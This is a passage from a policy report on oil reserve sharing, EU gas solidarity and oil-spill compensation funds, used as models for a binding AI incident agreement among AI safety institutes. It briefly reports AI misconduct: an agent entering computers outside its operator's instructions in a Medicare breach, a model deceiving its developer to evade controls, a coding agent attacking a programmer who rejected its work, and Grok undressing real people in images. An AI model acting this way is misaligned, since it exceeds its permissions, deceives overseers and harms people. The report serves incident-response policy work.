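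The founding treaty, whose current version is the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), requires members to hold emergency reserves. The minimum was at first 60 days of net imports and has been 90 days since 1980, so a country that imports 1 million barrels a day more than it exports must hold 90 million barrels. Each member must also keep a plan ready for cutting its oil consumption.

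Each member government must also make sure that oil companies operating in its territory give the IEA the data it needs to manage an emergency, and the IEA must keep that data confidential. None of the AI institutes' published agreements contains a duty to pass on company information.

The sharing duties apply when the members together lose, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil supplies equal to at least 7% of their usual consumption. Every member must then cut consumption by 7%, and the members share the available oil. If the loss reaches 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. If a single member loses supplies equal to more than 7% of its consumption, it absorbs the first 7% itself and the others cover the rest in proportion to their own consumption.

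### How the formula divides the oil

When the whole group is short of oil, the treaty sets each member's share in three steps:

1. Subtract the compulsory cut from the member's usual consumption. The result is its permissible consumption.
2. Calculate how far the group's supplies fall short of the members' combined permissible consumption. Divide this gap among the members in proportion to the reserves they must hold.
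3. Subtract the member's part of the gap, which it can cover from its reserves, from its permissible consumption. The result is its supply right.

A member whose production and imports fall below its supply right receives the difference from the others. A member with more than its supply right has to pass on the excess.

Suppose country A uses 600,000 barrels a day, of which it produces 200,000 and imports 400,000. Country B uses 400,000 and imports all of it. The two must hold equal reserves because their imports are equal. Exporters then cut B's supply by 100,000 barrels a day, which is 10% of the two countries' combined consumption.

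| Barrels a day | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual consumption | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Permissible consumption (7% less) | 558,000 | 372,000 | 930,000 |
| Part of the gap, covered from reserves | 15,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Supply right | 543,000 | 357,000 | 900,000 |
| Production and imports available | 600,000 | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| Transfer | Sends 57,000 | Receives 57,000 | |

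The exporters targeted only B, but both countries reduce their consumption by the same 7%. An embargo against one member is therefore less useful as a political weapon. B pays for the oil it receives, at a price based on comparable commercial sales.

The system also starts without a vote to approve it. Once the IEA's permanent staff find that the shortage has reached the threshold, government representatives have up to eight days to review the finding. Members must then apply the measures within 15 days, unless a special majority votes to stop or change them. A government that opposes sharing would have to persuade many others to help block it. Under the health regulations, by contrast, a government can delay reporting an outbreak by taking longer to assess it.

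### Why members have not used the sharing system

According to the IEA's official history, members had not activated the sharing system by the mid-1990s. The agency counts six emergency actions between 1974 and 2026, all of which were coordinated releases of oil outside that system.

The 7% threshold is part of the reason. During the oil crisis of 1979–81, some members lost less than this share of their supplies and still suffered serious economic strain. Paterson and Fleming report that in 1980 the IEA's director, Ulf Lantzke, told members that the system covered shortages caused by war, politically motivated cuts and natural disasters, but not those caused by market forces, strikes in producer countries or the industry's own operating problems.

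But some countries did lose 7%, and Sweden formally asked the agency to act in 1979. The members dealt with that shortage in other ways. The formal system would have taken some weeks to deliver oil. In 1981 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found errors in the system's data and no comprehensive way to settle disagreements over price, and questioned whether the system would work. It added that in most disruptions the United States would have to divert imports to other members, which may have made American officials less eager to use the system.

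In July 1984 the members adopted a more flexible procedure with no threshold, under which they decide case by case whether to release reserves or restrain demand. Scholars disagree about whether the members have ever formally used it, because it is so informal that it's hard to distinguish from ordinary coordination.

In the table of releases below, the 1991 figure comes from an IEA factsheet and the 2022 figure from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

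| Year | Cause | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Gulf War | Plan to supply 2.5 million barrels a day |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels |
| 2011 | Libyan civil war | 60 million barrels |
| 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 182.7 million barrels in two releases |
| 2026 | Iran war | 400 million barrels pledged in March; 349 million released by early November |

### The 2026 release

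The Iran war began on 28 February 2026 and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried 20 million barrels of oil a day. On 11 March the IEA's members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels. The countries' individual pledges came to 426 million (IEA, 2026). The United States pledged 172.2 million and Japan 79.8 million, together almost 60% of the total. Canada and Mexico promised extra production instead of stored oil.

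The agreement set an amount but no common deadline. Each member would release its oil over a period suited to its national circumstances, according to JPT's *IEA Vows Oil Release To Ease Pressure From Middle East Conflict*. Governments could insist on their own schedules because the IEA owns no oil and cannot order a release, as Mint's *G7 unlocks 100 million barrels* (2026) explains. Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* (2026) reports that the IEA expected the total to reach about 420 million barrels by the end of February 2027, almost a year after the pledge.

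Belgium took nearly eight months to act on its small share. The IEA's March list gave it 0.3 million barrels, but OilReview's *Бельгія вирішила вивільнити 35 тис. тонн дизельного пального зі стратегічних резервів* (2026) dates the government's agreement to join the release to 3 November. The energy minister had argued that reserves were meant to guarantee supply, not control prices. The IEA's *Oil security* likewise states that the response system is "not a tool for price intervention". Other governments were less strict. France sold diesel from its reserves to distributors at a discount, and Hungary's releases in March to support price caps halved its strategic reserve.

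By autumn diesel prices had reached record highs in many countries, and President Trump threatened to ban American diesel exports unless other governments released more from their reserves. On 2 October the G7, a group of large advanced economies, agreed to release 100 million barrels over four months and not to ban diesel exports among themselves. JPMorgan analysts thought the release mostly brought forward earlier pledges, according to Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026). EU governments also saw it as completing the March commitments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten*. By 3 October, 325 million of the 426 million barrels pledged had been released, according to The Straits Times' *325 million barrels of oil from strategic reserves released*, which left about as much as the G7 had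 agreed to release. Some members later went beyond their pledges, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026).

The sharing system could have made an export ban harder to impose, since a member with more oil than its supply right has to pass on the excess. But that duty was not in force, so the other G7 governments had to bargain over the threatened ban. The U.S. Code's *Authorities With Respect to International Energy Program* lets the American government put its rules for allocating oil to other members into effect only after the IEA has activated the treaty's allocation system.

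It is uncertain whether the 2026 shortage reached the treaty's threshold. By November the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of Gulf oil, according to the IEA outlook summarised in Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026), or roughly 11 million barrels a day since the war began. This was about a tenth of world consumption. But the treaty counts only the members' losses, and the United States and Canada import little oil from the Gulf, so the group may have lost less than 7%. Japan and South Korea depend heavily on the Gulf and were more likely to qualify individually. The agency called the March decision a "collective action", not an activation of the sharing system.

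### Whether the duty to hold reserves mattered

The treaty may have helped even though nobody activated its sharing system, because members could release only oil they had stored. The clearest evidence is that 119 million of the 426 million barrels pledged in 2026 came from stocks that governments require companies to hold. Few companies would pay to store that much extra oil by choice. IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) credits the use of stocks, along with new routes, new suppliers and flexible refineries, with avoiding far more severe effects. However, the agency has an interest in praising a system it runs. The 349 million barrels released by early November also replaced only about an eighth of the lost Gulf oil.

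Some of the oil would probably have been in storage without the treaty. According to the IEA history, members' stocks already equalled 109 days of net imports in 1975 and never fell below 168 days from 1983 to 1994. Those totals include oil held by exporting members, but they are too far above the 90-day minimum for the treaty to explain all of them. The United States made the largest pledge in 2026, although the treaty sets no minimum for it because the country now exports more oil than it imports.

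The duty to hold reserves probably made more difference to importers with smaller reserves. Austria, France and Turkey expected to need extra time to comply when they joined, and in 1993 the agency's board pressed members that had fallen short to provide timetables for catching up. Infostart's *Fontos bejelentés érkezett Magyarország olajtartalékairól* (2026) reports that Hungary set itself a deadline of June 2027 to rebuild its reserves and was back at 90 days in November 2026. EU law also requires member states to hold oil stocks, so the IEA treaty is only part of the reason they do.

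The duty to hold reserves applies all the time, so the agency can check compliance in an ordinary year and press a member that falls behind. The duty to share applies only after a finding that the agency has apparently never made. The oil case therefore supports a standing duty to keep resources ready, but Belgium's delay shows that holding a reserve does not commit a government to releasing it promptly.

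### The EU's duty to share gas

Gas is harder to redirect than oil because much of it travels through pipelines, so emergency help usually has to come from a neighbour. An EU regulation adopted in 2017 requires a member state to help a neighbour that can no longer supply its protected customers, mainly households and essential social services such as hospitals. The helper must send gas even if that means cutting off some of its own industry.

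The EU's courts can enforce the duty. In 2021 the Court of Justice confirmed, in a dispute between Germany and Poland over a pipeline, that energy solidarity is a legal principle and not just a political aim. But the 2017 regulation left the price, the calculation of compensation and the technical arrangements to agreements that neighbouring countries were supposed to conclude by December 2018.

When EU ministers discussed the problem in November 2022, neighbouring countries had signed only 6 of 40 possible agreements to share gas, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council agrees on substance of new measures on joint purchases of gas*. Russia had already stopped deliveries through Nord Stream, its main gas pipeline to Germany.

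Compensation was probably one of the harder points to settle. If a government shuts down a chemical plant to heat homes across the border, the owner will want payment for lost production as well as for the gas. Countries that expect to send gas want higher compensation than those that expect to receive it. Neither side lost much by putting off an agreement while gas was plentiful, but as in the model of ex ante cost-sharing for banks, the bargaining would have been hardest once one side urgently needed help.

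### The default terms of 2022

The EU filled the gap with temporary default terms, which applied only where neighbours had no agreement of their own. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/2576* (2022) took effect on 30 December 2022, four months after Nord Stream stopped. Under the default terms, the country receiving the gas pays:

- the market price of the gas
- the cost of any litigation or arbitration
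- other indirect costs, such as compensation for customers whose supply the helper cuts, up to 100% of the price of the gas

If the indirect costs exceed that limit, the helper can ask the European Commission to decide whether it should receive more. The governments had raised the limit to 100% during the negotiations, according to a Council of the EU negotiating note.

If a country sends its neighbour 100,000 megawatt-hours of gas at a market price of €100 each, the neighbour owes €10 million for the gas and up to another €10 million for indirect costs. If factories in the helping country lose €15 million because of the cuts, that country has to ask the Commission for the remaining €5 million.

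The regulation also extended the duty to help to countries with terminals for liquefied natural gas, which can redirect supplies without a pipeline to the country in trouble. It protected the gas that a country needs to maintain its electricity supply. The temporary rules were extended once and lasted until 31 December 2024, and EU gas legislation adopted that year made default terms permanent.

The EU experience supports including default terms in any duty to help. Neighbours had reached six agreements in five years, while the Council supplied terms for all the remaining pairs about two months after the Commission proposed them. But no government had to invoke the duty in the winter of 2022–23, so the terms were not tested in an emergency. They might also have discouraged some neighbours from negotiating better ones. The six agreements show that governments can settle the details themselves,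 though too few did so to protect most of the EU.

The Council could impose terms quickly because the EU treaties let it adopt emergency economic measures by majority vote. Most international agreements have no body that can do this, so their default terms have to be in the original text. The 1986 nuclear assistance convention includes default terms but no duty to help. For five years, EU countries had a duty to help but, in most cases, no terms for doing so.

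Default terms also need a way to resolve disputes, and the GAO found no comprehensive process for disputes over oil prices. Under the gas rules, the Commission decides claims above the limit.

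## Oil spills: an international compensation fund paid by importers

The international system for tanker spills has paid victims regularly since 1978, whereas no state has ever called on the nuclear compensation fund and the EU's bank resolution fund has never absorbed a loss. By the end of 2025 the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), an intergovernmental organisation in London, had dealt with more than 150 incidents and paid £823 million, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Companies that import oil finance the system through compulsory levies set by a treaty formula.

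### Three layers of compensation

The shipowner pays first. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, reproduced in the IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), a tanker's owner is liable for pollution damage even when not at fault, up to a limit that rises with the size of the ship. The limit does not apply if the owner caused the spill intentionally or recklessly. i-law's *International Maritime Conventions Volume III* explains that shipowners accepted strict liability on condition that it was limited and that cargo owners covered damage above the limit.

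The 1992 Fund pays what victims cannot recover from the shipowner because the damage exceeds the owner's liability limit, the owner has neither money nor adequate insurance, or the convention exempts the owner, as it does after an exceptional natural disaster. The third layer, the Supplementary Fund, is optional.

| Layer | Who pays | Limit for one incident, in special drawing rights (SDRs) |
|---|---|---|
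| Civil Liability Convention | The shipowner, normally through an insurer | 4.51 million for ships up to 5,000 tons, rising to 89.77 million |
| 1992 Fund | Oil importers in its 123 member states | 203 million, including the owner's payment |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil importers in its 34 member states | 750 million, including the first two layers |

The owner's liability for a ship of 42,820 tons is limited to SDR 28.4 million (SDR 4.51 million plus SDR 631 for each ton above 5,000). The 1992 Fund could add up to SDR 174.6 million. If the oil reached a member of the Supplementary Fund, victims there could receive up to SDR 547 million more.

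Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance up to the owner's liability limit. Member states must check this for every such ship that uses their ports, including ships registered in non-member countries. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, so they do not have to find an owner that may be a shell company in a distant country.

Small tankers can cause far more damage than their owners' liability limits cover, so many owners have voluntarily agreed to reimburse the 1992 Fund for compensation up to a total of SDR 20 million per incident. This agreement applies to the Terranova, a 498-ton tanker that sank in Manila Bay in 2024. Its owner's limit under the convention was only SDR 4.51 million.

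### How the levies work

Any company or public body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a calendar year must contribute to the Fund. Each government reports the names of these importers and the quantities they received, and the Fund invoices them directly. The government owes nothing unless it has volunteered to pay on their behalf.

IOPC Funds (2025) describes two kinds of levy. The General Fund covers administration and the first SDR 4 million of each incident's costs, and importers pay into it according to how much oil they received in the previous year. If an incident costs more, the member states set up a separate Major Claims Fund for it. Contributions to that fund depend on how much oil each importer received in the year before the spill, so a company cannot reduce its share by importing less afterwards.

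The members' assembly decides each autumn how much to raise, and payment is normally due the following March. The Fund sets the levy per tonne by dividing the total by the tonnes of contributing oil received in the relevant year. After the tanker Marine Honour spilled about 400 cubic metres of fuel oil in Singapore in June 2024, the assembly raised £30 million and then another £15 million. These levies were about £0.020 and £0.010 per tonne. An importer that had received 10 million tonnes in 2023 owed about £199,000 in March 2025 and £104,000 a year later.

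The treaty sets importers' shares before a spill, but they provide most of the money afterwards, whereas European banks spent eight years filling their resolution fund in advance. Raising money after a spill avoids leaving large sums idle and having to guess the cost of future spills, but it works only if the Fund can collect. Until contributions arrive, the Fund can make early payments from working capital, which the assembly has set at £19 million.

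When the Fund has settled all claims from an incident, it returns any surplus to the companies that paid. Overestimating the cost is therefore less of a problem for them, though they may wait many years for the refund.

### The Prestige

On 13 November 2002 the tanker Prestige broke up and sank off north-western Spain, spilling about 63,200 tonnes of heavy fuel oil that polluted the coasts of Spain, France and Portugal. Under the limits then in force, which were lower than today's, the insurer owed €22.8 million, and the 1992 Fund could bring total compensation to €171.5 million.

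Claims clearly exceeded that sum, and the convention requires the Fund to pay all claimants the same proportion of their established losses. The Fund therefore had to hold back money until it knew how large the claims would be. It advanced about €115 million to the Spanish government, according to IOPC Funds (2016). Some French claimants received 30% of their losses early because the French government agreed to have its own claim paid last.

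The Spanish Supreme Court ruled in January 2016 that the ship's master was criminally liable and that the insurer, the London P&I Club, was liable up to its policy limit of $1 billion. It settled the amounts in December 2018. After corrections, the award was €1,439 million, of which €885 million was for pollution damage and €554 million for "pure environmental and moral damages". The court accepted that the Fund did not have to pay for the second category.

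IOPC Funds (2022) reports that claimants in the Spanish proceedings were due 15.22% of their losses, 12.65% from the Fund and 2.57% from the insurer. A fishing business with an established loss of €100,000 would have received €15,220. The percentage implies total claims of about €1.1 billion, which is more than the pollution damage in the final award. The document does not itemise the difference.

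In April 2019 the Fund paid the court in La Coruña €27.2 million, almost all that remained under its limit. That November, 17 years after the spill, the court ordered the distribution of this money and the insurer's €22.8 million. By September 2022 the court had paid out €51.7 million and had been unable to distribute the remaining €39,000.

The case also shows that a national court can weaken an international limit. The conventions capped the insurer's payment at €22.8 million, but the Spanish court held the insurer liable for far more. London P&I Club (2017) criticised the Spanish courts' "bypassing of an established international Convention". Insurers price their cover assuming that courts will respect the cap, so more rulings like this could make cover more expensive or harder to find.

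The amount of damage was also disputed. According to Consorseguros' *Environmental liability*, Spain's public insurer estimated the state's loss at €811 million, and the Supreme Court preferred the insurer's appraisal to those of the Fund and the court's own experts.

Importers paid £119 million for the Prestige spill in four levies, the last due in 2014, or just under 9 pence for each tonne of oil they had received in 2001. By the end of 2025 the Fund had spent £106.6 million on compensation and £24.9 million on lawyers, experts and other costs, almost a fifth of its total spending. The Fund is still suing the American Bureau of Shipping, which had inspected and classified the ship. Both the Fund and the French government have appealed against a February 2025 judgment, according to IOPC Funds (2025).

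### The Erika, the Hebei Spirit and higher limits

The Erika sank off France on 12 December 1999. Importers paid £118 million for the spill between 2000 and 2003 and got £51.2 million back, in 2012 and 2014. The Hebei Spirit spill off South Korea on 7 December 2007 led to levies of £131.5 million, the largest in the 1992 Fund's history. The first levy was due in November 2008, so importers began paying within a year of the spill. The Fund returned £7.3 million to them in 2023.

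Governments raised the limits after large spills. Ten months after the Erika sank, they agreed to increase the maximum by about half, from SDR 135 million to SDR 203 million. The increase took effect in November 2003, a year after the Prestige sank, so it did not apply to that spill. It applied to the Hebei Spirit, which probably helps explain the size of that levy.

Governments adopted the Supplementary Fund in May 2003, six months after the Prestige sank. Its preamble refers to the difficulty victims face when the 1992 Fund can pay only part of each claim. At the exchange rate used for the Prestige, the Supplementary Fund's limit of SDR 750 million would have been about €950 million, enough to cover all the pollution damage in the final award, excluding interest. The Supplementary Fund has never paid for an incident, so its only costs have been administrative.

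### Why governments joined

The conventions apply when persistent oil from a tanker damages a member's territory or its waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, or when someone takes reasonable steps to prevent such damage. This trigger is easy to recognise because no government has to declare an emergency or judge whether the spill is serious enough, as it must under the nuclear notification convention.

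The damage is also fairly easy to price. Clean-up crews send invoices, and fishers and hotels can show what they used to earn. For harm to the environment itself, the conventions cover only lost profits and the reasonable cost of restoration. This rule excludes real losses, including much of what the Spanish court awarded, but it lets the Fund process claims in bulk. After the tanker Princess Empress sank in the Philippines in 2023, claimants, most of them in the fishing industry, filed 40,842 claims. By the end of 2025, 36,873 of these had led to a payment.

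Joining costs most governments very little, because private companies pay. In 2025 the Fund invoiced 261 contributors for more than £62 million. Importers in India received 17% of the contributing oil in 2024, and those in Japan and South Korea about 10% each. Thirty-eight members received no contributing oil, so their coasts were protected without local companies paying anything. Importing countries also have long coastlines to protect, and even the Prestige spill cost their companies only pence per tonne of oil.

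The largest importers still wanted protection against paying too much. In 2006, Japan received almost 32% of the oil on which the Supplementary Fund based its levy, but a temporary rule capped its share of the levy at 20%, and importers elsewhere paid the difference. The Supplementary Fund also treats every member as receiving at least 1 million tonnes of oil, so states with few or no importers must contribute too.

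Compulsory insurance makes the system cheaper for importers because, in most cases, an insurer pays the first part of the bill before the Fund pays anything.

Governments have copied this design for chemicals, liquefied gas and other hazardous cargoes, but slowly. They adopted a convention in 1996 and revised it in 2010, and it will take effect only on 29 November 2027, according to MarineLink's *IMO treaty on Hazardous and Noxious Cargo to Enter into Force* (2026). The delay seems to be partly because the first states to ratify risked having their importers pay for everyone. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden arranged to ratify together in April 2026 so that their companies would share the contributions more fairly.

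### Missing reports and uninsured ships

By November 2025, importers had paid 99.58% of the money the 1992 Fund had levied. Missing reports are a more common problem than unpaid levies. At the end of 2025, 30 member states and territories had not submitted all their oil figures, and the Dominican Republic was 26 years behind. The Fund cannot invoice an importer it doesn't know about, so other companies pay more.

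Since 2016 the Fund has withheld compensation from governments with two or more years of missing reports or unpaid contributions. It still pays fishers, hotels and other private victims in those countries. In 2023 the members authorised the director to send invoices based on estimates. The Supplementary Fund's rules are harsher. If a state is still behind a year after a warning, both its government and private victims permanently lose compensation for that incident.

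Russia was among the 16 states subject to the 1992 Fund's penalty at the end of 2025, apparently because importers there owed money. A year earlier, two Russian river tankers, Volgoneft-212 and Volgoneft-239, broke up in a storm in the Kerch Strait. Russia's environmental regulator put the damage at 84.9 billion roubles, but The Insider's *Rosneft contractors may pay less than 0.01% of damages* found that the companies responsible for the ships had hardly any assets and might pay only 4.2 million. The Fund lists both spills among its open cases.

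The Fund was designed for spills where the shipowner cannot pay, and it has also paid for one where the owner has not been identified. In February 2024 an uninsured barge called the Gulfstream sank off Tobago and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil. By the end of 2025 the Fund had paid 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars, about £4.9 million.

If many shipowners stopped insuring their vessels, importers would pay for the first layer of compensation as well as the second. Sanctions on Russian oil have made this more likely by encouraging a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with doubtful insurance or none. BIMCO, an association of shipping companies, reports in *IOPC Funds Meeting in London* (2025) that governments expressed deep concern about these ships in November 2025. Sanctions could also prevent a willing insurer from paying. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime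 Organization. The IOPC Funds* describes the risk that an insurer could not open the bank accounts it needs to compensate victims.

### The war exclusion

The 1992 Fund does not pay if it can prove that the damage resulted from an act of war. The Iran war made this exclusion important in 2026. *Two Slicks Appear in Gulf* (Tabrizy, Cartier and Saul, 2026) reported oil in Iranian waters in August amid attacks on tankers.

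The largest known dispute concerns the Caroline Bezengi, a tanker under EU and British sanctions that was carrying Russian crude. Its crew reported difficulties off Yemen on 8 June, apparently after an explosion on board, and the ship later grounded off Oman. By 10 August the slick covered about 390 square kilometres, according to ARY News' *Oil spill off Oman from tanker under sanctions against Russia spreads* (2026). Oman is a member of the 1992 Fund. According to karat's Substack essay *Nobody's Oil*, the Fund told Reuters it would not get involved because the case was being treated as an "act of war".

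Victims in Oman could sue the Fund in Omani courts, where it would have to prove that an act of war caused the damage. That may be hard, because nobody has claimed responsibility for the explosion and the cause was still unclear in August. Victims may receive nothing until a court rules.

Importers have good reason to want the exclusion, since they would otherwise have to insure every coast in a war zone without being able to estimate the cost. But the exclusion removes the protection when spills are most frequent. karat cites a Greenpeace count of more than 609 possible slicks in the region since February, although some may not have come from attacks or from tankers.

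### The United States and other absent states

The United States attends the Fund's meetings only as an observer. It has its own compensation fund, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which it finances mainly through a tax on oil. Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia are also observers, and China takes part in the 1992 Fund only for Hong Kong.

The Fund can operate without non-members such as the United States because member states have enough importers to share the cost. It pays for damage on members' coasts wherever the ship comes from. It collects nothing from American importers and does not cover spills on American beaches. An AI compensation fund that charged developers would depend far more on American participation, since most leading developers are American.

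## What a binding incident agreement among AI safety institutes would have to contain

No draft of a binding agreement on AI incidents is public. Scientists, commentators and governments have proposed parts of one since 2024, and governments have agreed in principle on one part, an alert line between the United States and China. An agreement among the institutes would have to cover the rest, from what triggers it to how members can leave.

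### The proposals and where they stand

In September 2024, two months before the Network's founding meeting, scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Venice and called for international emergency preparedness agreements. According to IT-Online's *Scientists call for global AI action to avert catastrophe* (2024), these agreements would commit national AI safety authorities to incident reporting, model registration and contingency plans, none of which appeared in the Network's mission statement.

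The most specific proposal followed a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI. In December 2025 users found that Grok would digitally undress real people, including children, in photographs they uploaded. According to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that hosts Grok. Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. xAI then blocked the images only in places where they were illegal.

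A proposal in Just Security calls for a standing "Rapid Response Network" of AI safety institutes, including a Chinese one, with a binding commitment to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm crosses a border. Separate agreements would oblige governments to respond "within their domestic capabilities" and set a minimum response that every party could manage.

The data exchange would have done little about Grok, because the images were public and the major governments reacted within days. They lacked power over a foreign company and a common rule on what it had to stop, so the proposal's duty to respond is more relevant there. A fast exchange of data suits cases like the Medicare breach, where the affected government knew nothing. No government appears to have taken up either part of the proposal.

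On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 endorsements, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and the European Commission. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and possibly a UN institution that would convene governments when a model passes a capability threshold. The statement is not binding and sets no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). France has since joined, so at least six of the Network's ten members support the call. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that week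 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

At a follow-up video meeting on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a voluntary pilot for reporting AI incidents. Interested countries would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then test ways to exchange it securely. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that he took aviation as his model because airlines and regulators study near misses as well as accidents. The pilot is still a suggestion, and Wong is not reported to have named participants or a start date.

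Canada has proposed a "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before their release (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). Prime Minister Mark Carney said in November that cooperation should "at a minimum" cover monitoring methods and lessons on responding to incidents (NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*). On 3 December Solomon called the board urgent but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether it would go ahead (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). A body with the Financial Stability Board's powers could recommend, but not require, that a government give warning of an incident.

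The alert line between the United States and China has progressed furthest. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the two sides kept the dispute over chip exports out of the proposal. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to it in Washington later that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American announcement, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese one. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen two days later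 and promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). There is no public evidence yet that the line is working.

The newest proposal came from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who told MPs at the end of November that he wanted the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27–28 November 2027. One of the compact's four parts would require developers to report incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

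### The trigger

Existing laws define a reportable incident mainly by the harm it has already done. Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only if death, injury or property damage follows. The law's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The one kind of event a developer must report even without such harm is a model deceiving the developer to get around the developer's controls.

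The Medicare breach would probably have met neither definition, because the agent obtained only aggregate statistics and file names.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to write a better trigger and test it. They drew eight criteria from AI laws and from rules in health, finance, aviation and other fields, and applied them in sequence:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
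2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
3. Does the incident demand immediate escalation? Examples are help with a biological or chemical weapon, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a five-level scale?
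6. Does containment require several countries to coordinate?
7. Does irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposes a weakness elsewhere?

The researchers worked through ten documented incidents and asked at each step what evidence was available at the time. Each incident ended in one of three outcomes.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (international coordination needed) | Espionage by Chinese-linked hackers using Anthropic's Claude Code; the Grok images; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
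| Alert (information sharing or support) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (no international response) | An alleged ricin plot in India, where AI's role was unconfirmed; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities to a user who later attacked a school |

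The Grok case shows why the fourth criterion matters. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image alone might count as moderate harm, so a law that applies only to single incidents may not cover the whole episode. The test also exposed a weakness in the scale. Under the scale's written descriptions, neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached the fourth level, "severe", in any one category. The researchers escalated both cases by judging the combined effect, and another team might have decided otherwise. The researchers also chose both the criteria and the ten incidents, so the results are better evidence of where definitions fail than of how often the framework is right.

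A treaty therefore needs numerical thresholds that an official can check, such as those in the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms. Under those rules, an incident's importance depends on whether it affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours, reaches two or more member states, or costs more than €100,000.

The institutes could combine the two approaches. A short list of events would trigger the agreement automatically, even if no one had been harmed. The list would include the theft of an advanced model's weights and any case in which an AI system, acting outside its operator's instructions, entered a computer in another member's territory. The second item covers the Medicare breach but leaves out criminals who use AI as a tool. Leaving them out would limit the workload. Burnham told MPs that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports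 of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. All other incidents would have to pass numerical thresholds, with incidents that share a cause counted together.

Slow and continuous harms fit neither part. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that counted as an incident, the agreement would always be activated, and activation would no longer signal anything unusual. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers regularly report the rate of such harms and that authorities respond when it rises abnormally. These requirements belong in a separate reporting clause.

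### The deadline and the information

Just Security's 24-to-48-hour period should start when an institute or other authority first receives a credible report. If it started when a government finished assessing the event, officials could gain time by assessing slowly, as they can under the health regulations.

Institutes usually learn of an incident from a developer, so the agreement also needs a deadline for developers, which each member would put into its own law. If a developer had 48 hours after discovery to tell its government, and that government had 24 hours to tell the other members, they would all know within three days. In the Medicare case, these deadlines would have removed about four weeks of the 84-day delay.

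The first message should go to every member, because in the early hours nobody may know which countries an agent has reached. It could be provisional and contain only the time, the type of system entered, whether the agent is still active, the traces others should look for, and a person to call.

Deciding what else to share is harder. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (March 2025), Thurnherr sorted the institutes' information into three tiers. She considered whether each kind was commercially sensitive, could help others build more capable models, or could endanger national security if it leaked.

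| Tier | Examples | Her recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share by default |
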